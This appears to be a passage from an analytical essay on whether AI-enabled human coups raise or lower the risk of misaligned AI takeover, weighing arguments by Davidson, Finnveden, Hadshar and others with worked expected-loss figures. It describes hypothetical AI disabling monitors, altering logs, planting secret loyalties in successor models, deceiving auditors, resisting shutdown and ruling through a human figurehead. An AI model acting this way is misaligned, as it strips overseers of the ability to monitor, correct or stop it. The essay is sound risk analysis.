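The government soon went beyond voluntary measures. That same month, it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a step the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

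Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, it was still unclear to Conner which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Early access for the government is part of what Forethought asked for, because it makes it harder for a company's leaders to hide what their AI can do. But Forethought also wanted legislators, auditors and other independent groups to have access. An unpublished framework run by the executive branch restrains the head of a company more than it restrains a president. A 30-day lead is fairly small at the pace of progress Forethought saw in 2025, though it would matter much more if automated research sped up as Davidson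 expects. Officials can use a test of hacking ability to learn how dangerous a model would be if it were misaligned, but not whether it is misaligned.

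## From April 2025: would a human coup lead to AI takeover or prevent it?

Most safeguards against AI-enabled coups also hinder misaligned AI, but preventing a coup could still do harm if the coup would have stopped something worse. A commenter raised this objection under the April 2025 post announcing Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report. In the post, the three had argued that work on coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people were doing it. On AXRP that August, Davidson similarly ranked AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance, but thought extra work on them would do more good because the problem was more neglected.

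The commenter thought this ignored how a human takeover would affect the risk of AI takeover. They argued that most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from competition between developers, which someone who seized power could end. If a human takeover would destroy 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover nearly all of it, then anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should welcome a higher chance of human takeover. A human takeover "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity", the commenter wrote. They assumed that a human takeover is equally likely whether the alternative is an AI takeover or a future in which nobody seizes power.

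### Which futures a coup would replace

Finnveden called this a good point but rejected the condition. Someone staging a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily have people monitor it, because most people oppose the coup. Misaligned AI could then very easily keep the power for itself. So if the AI does hand power to the plotter, alignment was probably going well, and AI would probably not have taken over anyway. Successful coups would therefore mostly replace futures in which neither humans nor AI would have taken over.

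Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that an AI takeover is a loss of 100, a human takeover is a loss of 10, and no takeover is no loss. Then add ten percentage points of human coups:

| | AI takeover | Human takeover | No takeover | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 10% | 60% | 31.0 |
| Added coups replace the other outcomes in proportion | 26.7% | 20% | 53.3% | 28.7 |
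| Only 5% of added coups replace an AI takeover | 29.5% | 20% | 50.5% | 31.5 |
| In proportion, but 30% of added coups end in AI rule | 29.7% | 17% | 53.3% | 31.4 |

In the second row, a third of the added coups replace AI takeovers, and the expected loss falls by about 2.3, as the commenter would predict. In the third row, which is closer to Finnveden's view, the expected loss rises by 0.5. In the last row, the plotters succeed but AI later takes power from 30% of them, so the expected loss rises by about 0.4 instead of falling.

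More generally, let *s* be the share of added coups that replace an AI takeover and *q* the share that end in AI rule. Each added coup avoids an average loss of 100*s* and causes an average loss of 100*q* + 10(1 − *q*), so added coups help only if *s* > 0.1 + 0.9*q*. When *s* is a third, they stop helping once *q* passes about 26%. All of this assumes human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover. If it is at least as bad, as Davidson was inclined to think in January, added coups never help.

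Finnveden accepted that anyone who believes the one-tenth figure has to be careful about how each measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. He thought it would be great if a government insisted on many more alignment audits to protect itself from a coup, but other measures could make AI takeover more likely.

### Would a successful coup show that alignment had worked?

Finnveden and Davidson agreed that a coup plotter gives misaligned AI an opening, but they disagreed about how much danger remains once a coup has succeeded. Finnveden thought AI takeover would then be much less likely. The coup would end the race inside the country. It would also be evidence against misalignment, because AI systems capable of seizing a country would have done so on someone's instructions and then handed that person the power.

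Davidson did not think the risk would fall so far, partly because he expected reckless competition between countries to continue. Finnveden answered that AI must already be very capable by the time a coup is possible, so a country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon afterwards. He thought a ruler who had overthrown his own government would probably be willing to try, but conceded that this argument doesn't work if the race is very tight.

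Davidson also thought that the handover of power was weak evidence that the AI was aligned. If misaligned AI had found it convenient to take over the United States through people, it might keep using them as it gained more power and discard them only later. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a misaligned AI would be to keep power for itself at the time of the coup. Suppose the prior chance that the AI is misaligned is one in three, and that aligned AI always hands over power. If misaligned AI would keep power 80% of the time, a handover lowers the chance of misalignment from 33% to 9%. If it would keep power only 20% of the time, because a human leader is still useful, the chance falls only to 29%. The second case seems closer to what would happen just after a coup in one country, when the AI may still have powerful rivals abroad.

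Davidson's remaining reason was that almost nobody wants a coup, and there are practical ways to make one harder, some of which (such as audits and better security) also reduce the risk from misaligned AI. If a coup in the United States were possible anyway, he would expect people to have neglected basic alignment work too, which would raise the starting chance of misalignment. If that chance were one in two, a handover would lower it to 17% or 44% in the two cases above. Finnveden's evidence would still be relevant, but the ruler could be in a lot of danger.

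### How a plotter could help misaligned AI

Davidson expects anyone attempting a human takeover to do things that greatly increase the risk from misaligned AI. A plotter might train advanced AI to hide its loyalties and pass every alignment audit, deploy it widely without proper safeguards, and get one company's systems into the armed forces. The plotter might also follow an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them or having them independently checked. Most of these steps would also help a misaligned AI. Davidson argues that the prospect of human takeover also gives developers more reason to race, since the winner could gain personal control and the losers could end up completely dominated.

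*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, describes such a plot. The chief executive of a company called OpenBrain has an AI assistant that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. The assistant believes it could make all the company's models secretly loyal to him if he disabled some of the AI monitors, altered some logs and gave it access to certain databases and computers. He already has many of the permissions, and he gets the rest from a few submissive employees by pretending to investigate insider threats.

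OpenBrain installed those monitors mainly to catch spies and hackers, but also to watch its AI for misaligned behaviour. By switching them off, the chief executive also removes a check on his own assistant. The assistant then makes a new model, Agent-4, secretly loyal to him, and Agent-4 passes the loyalty to its successor, Agent-5. The Project assumes that developers have solved alignment, so the loyalty is real. But if Agent-4 had goals of its own, it could pass those on in the same way.

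Misaligned AI that did a company's research could do this without any plot. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls this a "misalignment cycle". A plotter would make the cycle harder to break, because he has reason to get rid of anyone who might notice it.

Misaligned AI could also start the process itself. Davidson calls "divide and rule" a classic strategy for AI takeover, in which AI offers greedy people chances to increase their power and gains influence whenever they accept. He believes the conquistadors did something similar. Davidson argues that this strategy would be harder to use if proper processes stopped people from seizing power illegitimately.

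### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

The conquest of Mexico fits this comparison only in part. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, far too few to defeat the Aztec empire alone. Tlaxcala, an independent state surrounded by the empire, fought him briefly, then allied with him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses, and the survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. The following year, tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, many of them Tlaxcalan, joined the siege that took the city. The Tlaxcalans had beaten their old enemy but ended up under Spanish rule.

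The case supports Davidson's main point that a newcomer with a small force of its own can win by joining a local conflict, and that its allies may believe they are the ones using it. But the Tlaxcalan leaders already governed a state and chose an ally against a dangerous neighbour. They were not seizing power illegitimately out of greed, so rules against illegitimate power-seeking would not have stopped them. A lawful government that feared a rival could come to depend on misaligned AI for much the same reason, and safeguards aimed only at coups would not prevent it.

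The Tlaxcalans also knew that the Spaniards had their own aims, so they could bargain. In 1520 they could probably have destroyed what was left of Cortés's force. Under Spanish rule they kept some self-government and privileges that most other Indigenous peoples lacked, although epidemics killed much of their population. (Divide and rule doesn't fully explain Cortés's victory, since smallpox and reinforcements also helped him.) A plotter with deceptively misaligned AI would be worse off, because he would think it already worked for him and see no need to bargain.

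Bargaining power of this kind may not last. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, so that conflict harms it less and people more. In the model, people have leverage only if they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere. If they delay building a device that commits the AI to an agreement, they must negotiate with a stronger AI. A plotter who wanted guarantees would therefore do best to get them before the coup, while the AI still needed him.

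### Who rules when AI keeps a figurehead?

Finnveden raised a hard-to-classify case in which the AI is almost certain to end up in control after a coup, but for now keeps a human leader, who believes he is in charge, because this is convenient for international politics. If this counts as AI takeover, Finnveden's claim holds, because a true human takeover would seldom lead to AI takeover later. If it counts as human takeover, the claim fails, because the AI would probably replace the leader. Finnveden pointed out that the label makes no practical difference to how much human takeover reduces the eventual chance of AI takeover.

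The invented example supports this. In the last row of the table, coups that end in AI rule count as AI takeovers. If they counted as human takeovers instead, the expected loss would still be 31.4, because the average loss from an added coup would be 37 (30% of 100 plus 70% of 10) rather than 10. It would be a mistake to count them as human takeovers and still assume a loss of only 10.

A better test of who holds power than the label is how the AI would respond if the leader gave an order it strongly objected to, such as to shut itself down. If the AI would refuse or evade the order, it already holds the power, even if he never gives that order. But he has little reason to find out, since he may need the AI's help to stay in office. Smaller tests would prove little, because a patient AI could obey many orders it disliked.

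Outsiders would know even less. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive never stages an open coup. He rules like a shogun, with the president as a powerless emperor, and Chinese diplomats negotiate with him before a ceremonial meeting between the two presidents. The AI could likewise hold the real power while the chief executive serves as its figurehead. The Project says his takeover would look "basically identical from the outside" whether the AI is aligned or is exploiting him and will later turn on him.

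How long the figurehead lasted would depend on what the AI still needed from people. One forum commenter suggested that AI might have to keep some humans loyal early in a takeover, for instance to do physical work that its robots couldn't do well. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* recommends monitoring both AI's capabilities and how much it still depends on people for labour, chips and electricity. This would give some warning of when a figurehead might become dispensable, although his usefulness in diplomacy would be harder to measure.

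### Would the danger deter plotters?

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, offered as a reason for hope that a plotter who understood these risks might decide not to attempt a coup. A company that managed to build a secretly loyal AI would know that AI can hide its goals, so it should worry that the AI was also hiding other goals from the company.

Davidson was not convinced, because an AI can be capable of deception without being inclined to deceive, and the company might have good evidence from its own tests that the AI was not misaligned. He also expected secret loyalty to become feasible before deceptive misalignment. A plotter could have a million AI systems work out how to beat the auditors' tests and train the new model to pass them, whereas a model that became misaligned by accident would have to work out for itself how to pass tests it had never seen and when it was safe to act.

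Filan then supposed that the head of an AI company was 95% sure the AI was really loyal. The remaining 5% chance of hastening disaster would be a lot to risk for someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company might have accepted a similar risk when it released the model, and that adding a secret loyalty would not obviously make misalignment more likely. Filan answered that a plotter would also have to spread the AI more widely than the company otherwise would.

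Davidson had not considered this, and he agreed that it gave some hope. A plotter would need to get his AI into the military before a rival's AI controlled half of it, and fear of misalignment could deter him. But Davidson expected companies to deploy their AI everywhere anyway, because they would not be very worried about misalignment. Filan conceded that deploying, say, 20% more for the sake of a coup would probably not make the difference.

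The AI Futures Project also hopes that the risk of misalignment will deter some coups, since the chief executive it describes may have to be "unreasonably confident" that the AI is loyal when he can't inspect its goals. But this deters only people who take misalignment seriously. Those who go ahead will tend to underestimate it, so the average plotter is probably more likely to be wrong about his AI's loyalty than the average company head.

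### Estimates, and outcomes without a coup

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a company chief uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, and higher if they include small groups. These guesses are conditional on no AI takeover, so they don't cover a chief who seizes power and then loses it to his AI. If the chance of AI takeover were 30%, as in the invented example, the guesses would come to between 1.4% and 14% overall.

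The Project thinks a chief executive is less likely to take over if alignment is so hard that only a government-coordinated slowdown can solve it, because officials would then be watching the company closely. Davidson's inference seems to conflict with this, since he takes the possibility of a coup as a sign that alignment work has gone badly. The two views are compatible if weak oversight leads to both the risk of a coup and poor alignment work. Both dangers would be greatest if alignment were hard and there were no slowdown.

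*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also treats the two dangers as separate sides of a dilemma. But someone who stages a coup with deceptively misaligned AI could expose the world to both, one after the other.

Hadshar has since put more weight on power becoming concentrated without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she described a future United States that still holds elections. Parties use biased AI from big technology companies to help choose their candidates, who compete to offer the most generous state handouts to the unemployed. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and shapes what the public believes. In that future, nobody would order the AI to seize the country, so there would be no handover of the kind Finnveden regards as evidence of alignment. The oligarchs might be figureheads too if the AI systems filtering everyone's information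 were misaligned.

Hadshar thinks safeguards aimed specifically at power grabs, such as audits for secret loyalties, are helpful but narrow. She warns that they could backfire by making one group less likely to seize power and another more likely, without reducing the overall risk. A commenter on the April post had described a cynical version of this, in which leaders guard against coups by appointing their allies to supervise AI companies. Hadshar prefers measures that help in many scenarios, such as giving legislators, courts and investigative journalists access to the best AI. Such measures could also help people notice misaligned AI gaining influence, but only if the AI they relied on was not itself misaligned.

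Under Davidson's January essay, another commenter had doubted that the future would clearly belong either to one person or to one rogue AI. Humans might stay nominally in charge of rule-abiding AI while most decisions became too complicated for them to oversee. Someone might build an AI to enact his values and then have no further say in what it did. Many humans and AIs might respect one another's property, with none in overall control. Or a single AI might rule but be strongly committed to listening to people. The commenter thought many of these arrangements could eventually converge on something like a single nonhuman agent, but that their starting points might still matter a great deal.
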